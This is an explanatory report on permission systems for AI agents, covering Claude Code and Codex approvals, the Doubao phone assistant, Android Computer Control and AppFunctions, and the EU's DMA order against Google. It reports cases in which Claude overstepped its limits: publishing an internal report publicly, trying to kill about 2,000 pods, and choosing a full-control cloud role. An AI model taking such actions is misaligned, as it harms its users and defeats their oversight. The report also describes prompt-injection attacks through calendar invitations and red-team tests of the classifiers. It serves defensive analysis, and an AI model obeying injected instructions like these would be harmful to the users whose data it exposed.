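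Codex relies more on a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach. By default, it can read and edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but it has no network access. It asks before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| Action | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with its default settings |
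|---|---|---|
| Edit an ordinary project file | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Run a command that changes project files | Classifier usually reviews it | Goes ahead inside the sandbox |
| Run a command that needs the network | Classifier usually reviews it | Asks the user |
| Use an outside tool that declares itself destructive | Classifier reviews it, unless a rule decides | Asks the user |

These defaults depend mostly on what an action does. Anthropic wrote all the built-in tools listed in its *Tools reference*, but their permission requirements differ. In Manual mode, searching the project's files doesn't need permission, but editing a file, running most commands and publishing a web page do. A user's permission rules can cover both built-in and MCP tools.

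Codex's rule for destructive tools relies on the tool's own label, even if the tool is also labeled read-only. This carries little risk, because a false destructive label only causes an unnecessary question. Falsely labeling a tool harmless is more dangerous because it could let the tool skip a check, so MCP's trust rule matters most for labels of that kind.

Some settings let users grant trust by source. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, a user can approve all the tools from one MCP server or extension at once, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Approving a tool's results is a separate choice, so the user can let a tool run without a prompt and still review its results before the model reads them.

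### The case for inherited trust

A tool from the agent's own vendor adds no new party for the user to trust. The vendor wrote the software that runs the agent, including the part that asks for permission, and often trained the model too. It could secretly read a user's calendar without a calendar tool, and it could ignore a refusal at the permission prompt. The same argument supports letting a device maker's own apps receive permissions on Android without asking the user.

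An outside tool's developer may receive the user's data, and the agent's vendor may not know what the tool's code does. The vendor knows what its own tool is meant to do, so it has good reason to believe that tool's labels. If the agent asks the user about both kinds of tool in the same way, the user won't see this difference.

Needless permission prompts also make people less careful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Most of the prompts were probably for safe commands, so the 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people weren't reading the prompts.

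A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

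The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic also published the figures to support a change to its product. Even so, the decline over a session is the pattern expected from approval fatigue, and it is evidence against any system that asks users to approve everything.

This doesn't show that a vendor should exempt its own tools. Claude Code runs shell commands through a built-in tool, so a rule that trusted every Anthropic tool would have let through all of the dangerous commands, including the few that people caught. Anthropic reduced the number of prompts by having a classifier check actions, including those of Anthropic's own tools.

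### Honest tools that read strangers' text

Even a first-party tool adds a new party when it brings in text from someone else. A calendar reader, for example, returns whatever people have written in their invitations. An attacker can use this for prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The vendor's signature covers the calendar reader's code but not the invitations.

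The Model Context Protocol blog describes an attack that researchers demonstrated by putting malicious instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent could read the calendar through an MCP server and act on the instructions with a tool for running code on the computer. According to the post, the code tool is the crucial part, and the danger is the same whether that tool came through MCP or was built into the agent.

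This attack succeeds even when both tools function correctly. The calendar reader returns the event, and the code tool runs what the model sends it. Like the confused deputy on Android, the agent uses its own access on behalf of someone who doesn't have it.

The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three things that together make data theft through an AI agent possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A single vendor can easily supply all three. An email program, for example, holds private messages, receives strangers' messages and sends replies.

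Some vendors treat content retrieved by their own tools as potentially unsafe. Codex's built-in web search normally uses an index of pages that OpenAI maintains, which reduces the risk from malicious live pages, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. One of Visual Studio Code's older agent systems, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, separates permission to contact a website from permission to show its content to the model. The agent can contact a site on the user's trusted list without approval, but the site's content still needs review before it goes to the model.

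Claude Code uses two defences in auto mode. One checks tool results for suspicious instructions before Claude reads them and adds a warning if it finds any. The other is a classifier that receives the user's messages and most of Claude's proposed actions, but not the tool results. Text on a malicious web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, but the classifier also can't check facts that appear only in tool results. For this reason, Anthropic now blocks certain sweeping deletions if the folder name came only from a previous command's output. Claude can try again with the exact folder name written into the command.

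In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested these defences for Anthropic by running 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. In a real setting, a successful attack could have led to stolen data, financial fraud or another irreversible harm. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded when Codex used its automatic reviewer and 19.03% when Codex had full access and no reviewer.

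The test used the same simple browser tool for both companies' agents and left out the protections in their own browser extensions, so it compares models and approval systems, not complete products. Anthropic, which commissioned the test, notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol still show that an agent can be vulnerable through a tool that works as intended, and that checking the agent's actions reduces the risk.

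### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do damage with its vendor's tools when nobody has tricked it. Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which the classifier stopped Claude:

- Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers, or "pods", on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips.
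- Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

Anthropic doesn't attribute any of these to an attacker or a faulty outside tool. Claude had the means to do the task and chose a harmful way of doing it. A rule based on where Claude's tools came from would have treated these actions the same as a routine upload.

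A tool's name can be equally uninformative. Claude Code's built-in Monitor tool runs a command in the background and reports its output to Claude. Until version 2.1.236, a user's rule allowing Monitor stayed in force in auto mode, so any command Claude ran through it could skip the classifier. Claude Code now ignores such rules in auto mode, as it does rules that allow all shell commands, because they approve a tool without limiting what Claude does with it.

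The classifier's default rules are more specific about consequences. They block Claude from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but let it delete jobs it created during the session. They also depend on the destination. Claude Code trusts the project folder and the online code repositories linked to it when the session starts, but not a repository Claude adds later.

Judging consequences is harder than checking a signature. In the study with paid testers, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked it with synthetic examples for two weeks. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on those examples and a second set Anthropic hadn't seen. These attacks were designed to find its weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

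A label on a single tool can't capture every consequence of using it. "Read-only" means that a tool changes nothing, but a read-only tool that requests a web page can still send out private data in the web address. The Model Context Protocol blog gives the example of a tool that searches email, where the risk depends on whether the agent can also send the messages out.

By March 2026, developers had made five proposals for new MCP annotations or related features. One, from GitHub and OpenAI, covers trust and the sensitivity of data. If a label identified tools that return untrusted content, the agent's software could apply stricter rules after using one, such as requiring approval before anything leaves the computer. The software would enforce these rules itself, because a label doesn't make the model resist malicious instructions. The blog post recommends sandboxes or network controls where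 a developer needs a guarantee.

### Tools that change after approval

Trusting a publisher also means trusting whatever it releases next. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server change its list of tools and notify the agent's software when it does. A user might approve a server that can only read a calendar, and later find that it can also send invitations.

Approving a whole server makes this easier to miss. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that one rule in Claude Code can cover every tool from a named server. Such a rule would also cover tools added to the server later. Approving one tool at a time avoids this but leads to more prompts.

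Microsoft's planned ban on changing tool definitions at runtime would stop a server from getting approval for one set of tools and then switching to another. But the publisher could still release a new version with a valid signature, or change the code behind a tool without changing its description.

Microsoft also wants servers to be signed so that it can revoke bad ones. Revocation works only after someone notices the problem, and it has a poor record on Windows.

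An attacker could also tamper with an AI vendor's software before the vendor signs it, as probably happened with Keenadu on Alldocube's tablets. A permission prompt may not help much against that if the tool is the vendor's own, because an attacker who can alter everything the vendor publishes could remove the prompt from the agent. The objection to trusting the vendor's own tools is stronger when the tool runs separately from the agent, as an MCP server does, because an attacker might then compromise the tool but not the software that checks it. In that case, Microsoft's decision to contain Windows' own servers would limit the damage even if the user noticed nothing.

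### Three tools under three rules

Almanac is a hypothetical assistant whose vendor supplies a calendar reader, an email sender and a file deleter. A user asks it to check her Thursday meetings and tell the organiser of the first one that she will be late. A stranger has sent her an invitation for the same day, and its description contains instructions for the assistant to email her payslips to an unfamiliar address and then delete the originals.

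Almanac's vendor could adopt one of three rules:

- **Provenance rule:** the vendor's own tools run without a prompt, and outside tools need approval.
- **Consequence rule:** tools labelled read-only run without a prompt. Any tool that sends information out or permanently deletes something needs approval, whoever made it.
- **Both:** a tool runs without a prompt only if its label says it is read-only and the label comes from a trusted source.

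The table adds an outside company's calendar reader, which also claims to be read-only.

| Tool | Provenance rule | Consequence rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's calendar reader | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Vendor's email sender | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Vendor's file deleter | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Outside calendar reader | Asks | Runs | Asks |

If the model follows the stranger's instructions, the provenance rule lets it send the payslips and delete them without prompting the user, because every tool involved is genuine. The other two rules give her a chance to stop both actions. But the consequence rule alone relies on the developer's claim that the outside reader is read-only, and that reader might be copying her diary to the developer.

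The combined rule handles all four tools better, but it would ask her to approve even the email she requested. Almanac could reduce these prompts by allowing a message to someone she has named in her request, as long as it contains nothing private that she didn't mention. The message to the organiser would then go out, while the one with the payslips would still need approval. Claude Code's classifier similarly lifts some of its blocks when the user has named the destination.

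She might approve it anyway, as most of Anthropic's testers did with the dangerous command. The prompt should at least show the address and the attachments, in line with the MCP specification's advice to show users a tool's inputs before running it. For the file deleter, Almanac could do better by moving files to a bin, where she could restore them for 30 days, and asking only before deleting them permanently.

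Almanac could also restrict the outside calendar reader instead of trusting it. In a sandbox that could connect only to her calendar service, with read-only access, the reader would have no direct way to send her diary to its developer. Almanac could then run it without a prompt and without relying on its label. It would still have to treat the invitations as untrusted, as it would with its own reader.

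## AI assistants that hold a phone maker's permissions, 2025 and 2026

Much of what a user wants a phone assistant to do happens inside other companies' apps. Coding agents mostly work with tools built for them, but most of these apps offer an assistant no tools. The assistant can still operate the apps if it can see the screen and tap it as a person would. Android's sandbox normally prevents one app from doing this to another, so the assistant needs special access from whoever controls the operating system.

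In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, got that access through a system permission from the phone maker ZTE. Google has built a different arrangement into Android, in which an assistant is eligible for access based on who made it, but the user still has to agree.

### ByteDance's assistant on a ZTE phone

ByteDance launched the Doubao Mobile Assistant on 1 December 2025 on ZTE's Nubia M153. The phone cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) and was at first available only to developers and people in the industry, according to Lv, Li and Zheng in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. Users could ask the assistant aloud to make a booking, place an order, track deliveries from several shops or reply to a message, and it would move between apps to do it. ByteDance planned to license it to other Chinese phone makers, according to Scientific American's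 *The Her Talking Phone May Have Arrived*.

The assistant had INJECT_EVENTS, a signature permission that lets an app send taps, swipes and key presses to other apps, which can't distinguish them from the user's own. In Android's published code, the permission covers only input. Capturing the screen needs separate access, which ZTE presumably granted too, though news reports say INJECT_EVENTS also let the assistant read the screen.

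ZTE makes the phone, so it probably either signed ByteDance's assistant with its platform key or built the tapping function into a component that already had the platform signature. One technician told the news service Yicai that the assistant was "essentially set up as part of the operating system".

The usual reason for skipping consent, that the maker already controls the phone, is weaker here because ByteDance's model chooses what to tap.

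### How the apps reacted

On 3 December several owners reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, had logged them out after the assistant tried to use it. The on-screen message mentioned an abnormal login environment. The Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank apps warned users to turn the assistant off before continuing. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and its payment service Alipay also blocked the phone.

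WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security measures. This is plausible because fraudsters also use automated taps, and a large payment app would look for them. The explanation leaves open whether Tencent could have made an exception for the assistant and chose not to.

ByteDance's Doubao team replied on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that no hacking was involved. It confirmed that INJECT_EVENTS is a system-level permission, but said the assistant needs the user's authorisation before using it. It also said the assistant would not make payments or complete identity checks for the user, and would not store screen content in the cloud for training.

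It is unclear from the reply who enforces the user's answer to a request for authorisation. Android grants signature permissions without a prompt, so ByteDance or ZTE must have added any such request on this phone. The promised limit on payments also depends on the assistant's own design, because INJECT_EVENTS doesn't distinguish a tap on a search button from a tap on a "pay" button.

The user's agreement also doesn't help a bank that receives the assistant's taps. Sacks reports that banks couldn't tell the assistant's actions from the customer's, which made fraud harder to detect. If someone tricked the assistant into moving money, the bank's records would look as though the customer had done it.

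### What happened to the screen images

A widely shared video added to the alarm. It showed a user finding their bank balance in a copy of their phone's screen on other devices logged in to Doubao. Other users tried the same thing and found card balances, unpaid bills and investment accounts.

An industry expert told the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that the phone uploads an image of the screen at each step of a task that needs planning. The expert said ByteDance's servers process the images but don't keep them or use them to train models. The assistant remembers preferences, such as iced coffee without sugar, only if the user turns on a memory function, and it stores them on the phone.

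The video and the expert's account are compatible. The video is evidence that sensitive data left the phone, but not that ByteDance kept it. Even brief processing affects people who never agreed to it, because a picture of a chat includes the other person's messages.

### Security or market power

Defenders of the phone thought the app companies were protecting their business. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had taken a bite of someone else's cake and might want the whole thing. Apps earn money partly by keeping people's attention, and a user whose assistant orders the food doesn't see the app's advertisements or dessert suggestions.

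The banks' warnings are the best evidence that the security concern was genuine, since banks depend much less on advertising and have to deal with fraud. Tencent and Alibaba have more mixed motives because they compete with ByteDance. Alipay accepts AI agents when it sets the terms, as with its own portal, Zhixiabao, through which agents can use food delivery and financial services inside Alipay.

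A few weeks before the Doubao launch, users of Tencent's WeChat reported that the app might have blocked Huawei's assistant from starting calls. If so, Tencent wasn't objecting only to ByteDance. The block would be equally consistent with a general security rule and with a wish to keep every outside assistant away from WeChat.

The app makers probably had both motives, and a commercial interest doesn't make the security problem less real. A better test would be to give apps a reliable way to recognise an agent and stop it before a payment. If an app still blocked every agent after that, its maker would have a much weaker security argument for doing so.

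The same argument reached the US courts in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon said the agent's shopping broke its terms of service, while Perplexity called Amazon a bully and argued that people have a right to use their own AI tools.

### The response in China up to March 2026

On the day the phone went on sale, a Chinese industry body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, published guidelines that prohibit agents from getting around another app's verification by imitating a user. Lv and colleagues wrote that dual authorisation, which presumably requires both the user and the app to agree, would take time to set up. A financial technology alliance later issued recommendations on how agents should handle data in financial apps.

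The government moved more slowly. Soon after the launch, industry contacts told Sacks in Beijing that regulators wanted to watch the phone in use before deciding what to do. As of March 2026, no rule stopped other phone makers from giving an AI assistant a permission like INJECT_EVENTS. ByteDance was exploring partnerships with Lenovo, Vivo and others.

Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University has proposed standards, possibly binding ones, under which the assistant would detect riskier actions and return control to the user. Other proposals would keep chats and photos on the phone instead of sending them to the cloud. Some would use competition law, for example to stop Doubao from steering shoppers to ByteDance's own Douyin store, which it could do even if it were perfectly secure.

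AI assistants can also control a phone through Android's accessibility services, which let software read the screen and tap for people with disabilities, so a ban on giving assistants INJECT_EVENTS wouldn't be enough by itself. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, examined six phones with AI agents and found that the agents turned on accessibility services without telling the user. The agents could then see chat logs and bank card passwords. Some phones turned the access off after the task, but others left it on after booking a taxi.

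### Computer Control, step by step

In an early demonstration in 2025, Google showed an experimental assistant that relied on similar workarounds. It recorded the screen and used the accessibility system to tap. The assistant occupied the phone while it worked, and an incoming call could have interrupted it, according to Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025).

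Computer Control is Google's purpose-built replacement. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) announced a preview in February 2026 on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones and some Pixel 10 models. Google's assistant, Gemini, could use Computer Control in selected food delivery, grocery and taxi apps in the United States and Korea.

A session goes through these steps, according to Google's *Android Computer Control*:

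1. The assistant must already have the privileged permission ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL. Google restricts the framework to assistants that the device maker preinstalled.
2. The assistant asks Android for a session and names up to six target apps, which it will use one after another. Android allows one active session at a time.
3. Android shows the user a dialog asking whether the assistant may automate those apps.
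4. If the user agrees, Android runs the target apps on a separate virtual display, in the background.
5. The assistant opens an app there, captures the screen, decides what to do and sends taps, swipes or text. It repeats this until the task is finished.
6. The assistant can hand control to the user, for example to confirm a payment, and the user can also ask to take over.

utzcoz (2026), a blogger who analysed Android's source code, found that Android refuses to start a session while the phone is locked and ends the session if the assistant's process dies. The code utzcoz read allowed five sessions at once, not one, so Google may have tightened the limit or set it differently on actual phones.

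Android Authority found another condition in a test version from October 2025. Android would give the permission only to an app whose signing certificate was on a list in the operating system, so being preinstalled would not have been enough.

In the Android Open Source Project, the dialog in step 3 belongs to a system package separate from the assistant, with its own permission for managing consent. The system checks the user's answer before it creates the virtual display. The assistant therefore can't skip the question or record a "yes" that the user never gave. On a Pixel, Google supplies the assistant, the dialog and the system, so this design protects users more from a faulty or compromised assistant than from Google.

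The virtual display also limits where the taps can go. A Computer Control session can be tied to a list of apps, whereas INJECT_EVENTS isn't. utzcoz describes a strict mode that lets only the target apps open on the display and a legacy mode that lets almost any app open. Even the legacy mode blocks the app that shows Android's permission prompts. Otherwise, an assistant could open a prompt there and tap "Allow" itself.

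### What the user agrees to

Android has a setting called "Screen automation" with three choices: always allow, ask every time and don't allow. 9to5Google reported in *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* that "ask every time" was the default in a test version of Android 16, and that the Google app, which runs Gemini, was the only app listed. According to the setting's text, the app will be able to see and interact with other apps' screen content, even in the background.

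The three-way setting applies to the assistant as a whole, so a user can't, for example, let Gemini reorder groceries but stop it from opening a dating app. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google promises a switch for each app and a record of which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. While Gemini is working, a notification that the user can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen.

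Consent to a session doesn't cover every action in it. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* says Gemini may pause and ask the user to take control to enter a password or payment details, sign in, create an account or complete a transaction. Gemini also aims to ask before sending a message or changing a delivery address.

Gemini has to detect these moments itself. Android can confine it to a food delivery app, but can't distinguish a tap that adds a drink from one that places the order. Google warns that Gemini might buy something without permission, either by mistake or because of prompt injection, and tells users that they are responsible for what it does. Android's limits are therefore more reliable than those that depend on the model, but much less precise.

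Employers have more power to block automation than individual users do. Android 17 reached Pixel phones on 16 June 2026, according to Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise*. It prevents automation inside work profiles, the separate area of a phone that holds an employer's apps and data. Administrators can also turn automation off altogether on phones that their company fully manages, according to Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17*.

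### Eligibility and consent

A preinstalled app store can get INSTALL_PACKAGES without asking the user. In Computer Control, an assistant with the required origin and permission must still ask the user for a session, and it doesn't get one if the user refuses.

Restricting the dialog to assistants that the device maker chose keeps malware from requesting access. Android still requires the user's consent because the device maker can't know whether a particular person wants an assistant to use their grocery app at a given time.

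People who prefer another assistant can't give a downloaded one this access, even if they understand the risk and want to accept it. This is one reason the restriction has become part of a dispute between Google and the EU. Android could check provenance less restrictively by accepting any assistant that passed a review, wherever the user got it, and identifying it by its certificate.

### AppFunctions and its changing permission

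AppFunctions works more like the tools in the Model Context Protocol. An app's developer writes functions for assistants to call, such as one that creates a reminder, and describes what each one does. Android keeps an index of these functions. The assistant calls one from the index, and the app runs it without the assistant seeing the app's screen. On the Galaxy S26, Gemini can use AppFunctions to fetch pictures of a user's cat from Samsung's Gallery app.

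An assistant can combine functions from different apps. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a user who wants to put the ingredients from Lisa's emailed recipe on a shopping list. The assistant calls the email app's search function, picks out the ingredients and passes them to the shopping app.

To call another app's functions, the assistant needs EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS. Google has changed this permission's protection level several times:

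| Version | Protection level | Who can have the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Early code | internal\|role | Preinstalled apps in the phone's assistant role |
| Later code | internal\|privileged | Privileged apps |
| Reference for Android 17 | internal\|privileged\|knownSigner | Privileged apps, and apps whose certificates are on a list |
| Reference for version 37.2 | normal | Any app that requests it, though a separate allowlist decides who can use it |

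The base type "internal" means a matching signature isn't enough, so an app must qualify through one of the flags that follow. The first change is in code that the e Foundation publishes, and the third row comes from Google's permission reference for Android 17. Liao wrote the code for the move to "normal" in *Merge "Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission" into main*.

The permission now gives an app little access by itself, so the final change is a smaller relaxation than it looks. According to Google's *Manifest.permission*, Android checks an allowlist when an app tries to use AppFunctions, and an entry on that list can bring further requirements. Google's overview still calls the permission privileged and reserves it for authorised system assistants, which matches the older versions.

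The allowlist is better designed than some of Android's earlier ones. In the code that utzcoz examined, each entry contains a package name and a signing certificate, so an impostor can't qualify by copying a name. Google's code can update part of the list separately from the firmware. An assistant's eligibility could therefore depend on its certificate instead of the folder it was installed in, and the list could in principle include an assistant that the user had downloaded.

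Consent is weaker here than in Computer Control, at least for now. Liao's change lets the user approve or refuse each assistant's access. But Google's *AppFunctionManager* describes an exception: Android grants "always allow" access by default to apps that haven't yet adopted the new controls. The user can restrict or block this access in the settings, but has to know to look there. Google plans to end the exception in a future release.

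The default is easier to defend for AppFunctions than it would be for screen automation, because the assistant can reach only what the other app's developer chose to offer. It could still cause harm, because a function that searches email exposes private messages even if the developer meant well, and the user may not have agreed to let a particular assistant use it.

Android also keeps a record of assistants' calls to apps. According to utzcoz, the record covers seven days and includes which assistant called which app, when, and whether the user had requested or scheduled the action.

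### What the target app can decide

Suppose someone asks an assistant to tell Ines that the ferry is late, using an invented app called Harbour Chat. An assistant that operates the screen will probably see the list of recent conversations and Ines's latest messages before it reaches the text box. With AppFunctions, Harbour Chat's developer could offer a function that sends a message to a named contact but none that reads conversations. The assistant could then send the message without seeing anything Ines had written.

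| | Doubao phone | Computer Control | AppFunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes an assistant eligible | The phone maker gives it INJECT_EVENTS | The phone maker preinstalls it with ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL | An allowlist includes it |
| Who asks the user | The assistant, according to ByteDance | Android | Android, but it may allow access by default |
| What the assistant can reach | Other apps' screens | The target apps' screens | Functions the target app offers |
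| What the target app can do | Try to detect the assistant and block it | Nothing that Google's guide describes | Choose its functions and turn them off |

With AppFunctions, Android also gives Harbour Chat the calling assistant's package name and signing details, so Harbour Chat's developer could accept one company's assistant and refuse another's. Another app can't bypass Android and connect to the functions directly, because the connection requires a signature permission that only the system has. The target app can use provenance to protect itself, whereas on the Doubao phone provenance helped only the assistant.

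Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells developers that they are "fully in control" with AppFunctions, while the preloaded assistant is in control with Computer Control. Google presents Computer Control as a convenience because the assistant can operate an app without any new code from its developer. This also means that developers who don't want an assistant in their app have no integration code to withhold.

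That affects how voluntary AppFunctions is. Gemini doesn't use screen automation on apps available as Connected Apps, Google's scheme for linking apps to Gemini, and developers who want Gemini to use an app's functions must register them through that scheme. Harbour Chat's developer could therefore replace screen automation with a narrower set of functions. If the developer offered none, Gemini might still operate the app through its screen. The preview covers only a small selection of apps, and McCullough says Google is working with a few developers, so this isn't yet a general problem.

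Sacks asks whether an assistant should need the app's authorisation when the phone's owner has already told it to act. The owner's claim is strong when the assistant only does what the owner could do by hand, such as reordering last week's groceries. If apps had a right to refuse, a shop or a messaging service could shut out assistants that compete with its own. But the owner can't consent for Ines, and a bank still needs to know whether a customer or a program approved a transfer.

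An app could address those two problems without a general veto if it had the right to know when an agent is operating it and to require a person to take over on certain screens. Computer Control already supports this kind of handover, but the assistant or the user starts it, and Google's guide describes no way for the target app to require one.

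## The EU dispute over Android features reserved for Google's assistant, 2026

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ordered Google to open Computer Control and other restricted Android features in the EU to assistants that users download. Google must give rival assistants the same access to Android that its own services have, but it may require them to pass an assessment before they can use the most sensitive features. Google has challenged the order in court.

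### What Article 6(7) requires

The order applies the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, which sets rules for the companies that run the largest digital platforms. The DMA calls these companies gatekeepers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is one, and has had to follow the rules for Android since March 2024.

Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must let other companies use the same features of its operating system that its own services use, free of charge and just as effectively. If Gemini can operate a grocery app in the background, a competing assistant is entitled to do so too. The one exception is that a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system, but it must justify them.

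The Commission used a procedure called specification, in which it spells out what a gatekeeper must do to comply. It opened the case in January 2026 and published a draft for comment in April, as described in its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*. The final decision is legally binding. It isn't a finding that Google broke the law, and the procedure can't lead to a fine, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

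The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers about the decision, says that many key features are almost exclusively available to Gemini and closed to assistants that users install. Google replies that phone makers can already build in outside assistants that they have vetted. Both accounts of the situation before the order can be true, because an outside company can get deep access if a phone maker agrees, as ZTE did for ByteDance, but the phone's owner can't grant it.

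### The 11 features

The order covers 11 features. For five of them, Google may set eligibility conditions.

| Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Can Google set conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Home button or navigation handle | Open when the user presses and holds it | No |
| Always-on wake words | Respond to its own spoken phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and choose to share | Yes |
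| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions unprompted, based on the screen or location, for example | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Call functions that apps offer, for example through AppFunctions | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate apps on a separate display, as Computer Control does | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
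| Built-in AI models | Use models already on the phone, such as Gemini Nano, on equal terms | No |
| Its own AI models | Install and run models on the phone's hardware | No |
| Background execution | Keep working when the user isn't looking at it | No |

Google has to provide these features on other manufacturers' Android devices as well as its own. It can't make a rival's users go through unnecessary steps, or reserve a feature for the phone's default assistant. When Google's services get a new function within one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time. Phone makers can still choose which apps to preinstall and which assistant is the default.

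Most of the changes are due in Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

The order also requires Google to open some of its own apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps, to rival assistants. Other developers can decide which tasks to offer assistants. But according to Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a blog post critical of the order, they can't offer those tasks only to Gemini. If that is right, the developer of a messaging app could refuse all assistants but couldn't accept only Google's, and developers would lose some of the freedom that AppFunctions gives them to choose assistants by who made them.

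### How an assistant will qualify

Because the five features are sensitive, the Commission allows eligibility conditions for them. The conditions must concern privacy, security or integrity, and must apply equally to every company. Google can't add commercial requirements.

Google still has to write the detailed criteria, within limits set by the order. Alba Ribera Martínez, a critic of the decision, quotes several of these limits in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026). They fall into three groups:

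- **What the assistant can do.** It may need "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it work out what the user wants and act on it by itself.
- **How well it resists attack.** It may have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which would presumably include prompt injection.
- **How its developer works.** The developer may have to show that it "remains abreast of emerging AI-based vulnerabilities" and has procedures for checking the assistant's resilience.

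Almanac, the hypothetical assistant with the calendar reader, could get screen automation as follows:

1. Google publishes draft terms by 1 February 2027 so that the Commission and other companies can comment, and final terms by 1 May.
2. From 1 May, Almanac's developer can apply for certification. Google can carry out the assessment, and so can independent organisations called trusted certification authorities.
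3. The assessor has four weeks from receiving the application to decide.
4. If Almanac passes, it becomes a "Qualified AI assistant" and can use screen automation once Google has released it to outside companies.
5. The phone's owner decides whether to let Almanac use it.

Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the five features only if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause severe and immediate harm to users. Google also appoints the body that hears appeals.

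Almanac can currently use Computer Control only if a phone maker preinstalls the assistant. Under the new rules, its access will depend mainly on whether it meets the published criteria. Android will still need to check the app's signature to confirm that it is Almanac, since an impostor could otherwise use Almanac's certification. But the reason for trusting Almanac would be that it had passed the assessment.

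An assessment can go out of date, however. Almanac's vendor could switch to a different AI model on its servers the day after certification, and the app on the phone would keep the same signature. The criteria about the developer's procedures may help, but Google will have to decide which changes require a new assessment.

### The Commission's case for equal access

About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices. The Commission argues that competitors can't offer an equally useful assistant on those devices without the access Gemini has. For example, a rival assistant can't order dinner for someone if Android blocks it from using the restaurant's app, however good its model is.

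In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, Fiona Scott Morton (2026), an economist at the think tank Bruegel, develops this argument from the history of web search. Google paid phone makers, browser companies, mobile operators and Apple tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. Rival search engines got too few searches to improve their results. Authorities in the EU and the United States then spent more than a decade trying to undo the monopoly, largely without success. Scott Morton also points out that most people use only one phone, so an assistant held back on that phone has no other good way to reach them.

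AI assistants can also improve by learning from how people use them, so an early lead could grow in the same way. Scott Morton acknowledges that the market now has strong competitors and that it isn't clear whether Google will try to shut them out. She still argues for acting before a monopoly forms, because past attempts to break one up have worked badly.

Google points out that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. This shows that an assistant can succeed as an ordinary app while people mainly want to chat with it. It is weaker evidence about a market where people expect their assistant to do tasks for them, such as booking a taxi.

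The Commission had already rejected one argument for treating outside companies differently in a similar decision in March 2025, on how Apple must open the iPhone's operating system to other companies' connected devices. As Ribera Martínez quotes the decision, a gatekeeper can't justify a restriction "by the mere fact that third parties are not the gatekeeper" and are therefore untrustworthy. The Commission called such trust "a subjective assessment exclusively within the gatekeeper's control", which nobody else could verify.

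Under this principle, a gatekeeper cannot refuse an assistant access solely because of who made it, but may still refuse for reasons that an outsider can check. For example, if testers could repeatedly trick an assistant into sending out private files, Google would have evidence of a flaw in the assistant itself, and the same evidence would count against Gemini if it had that flaw.

### Google's security case

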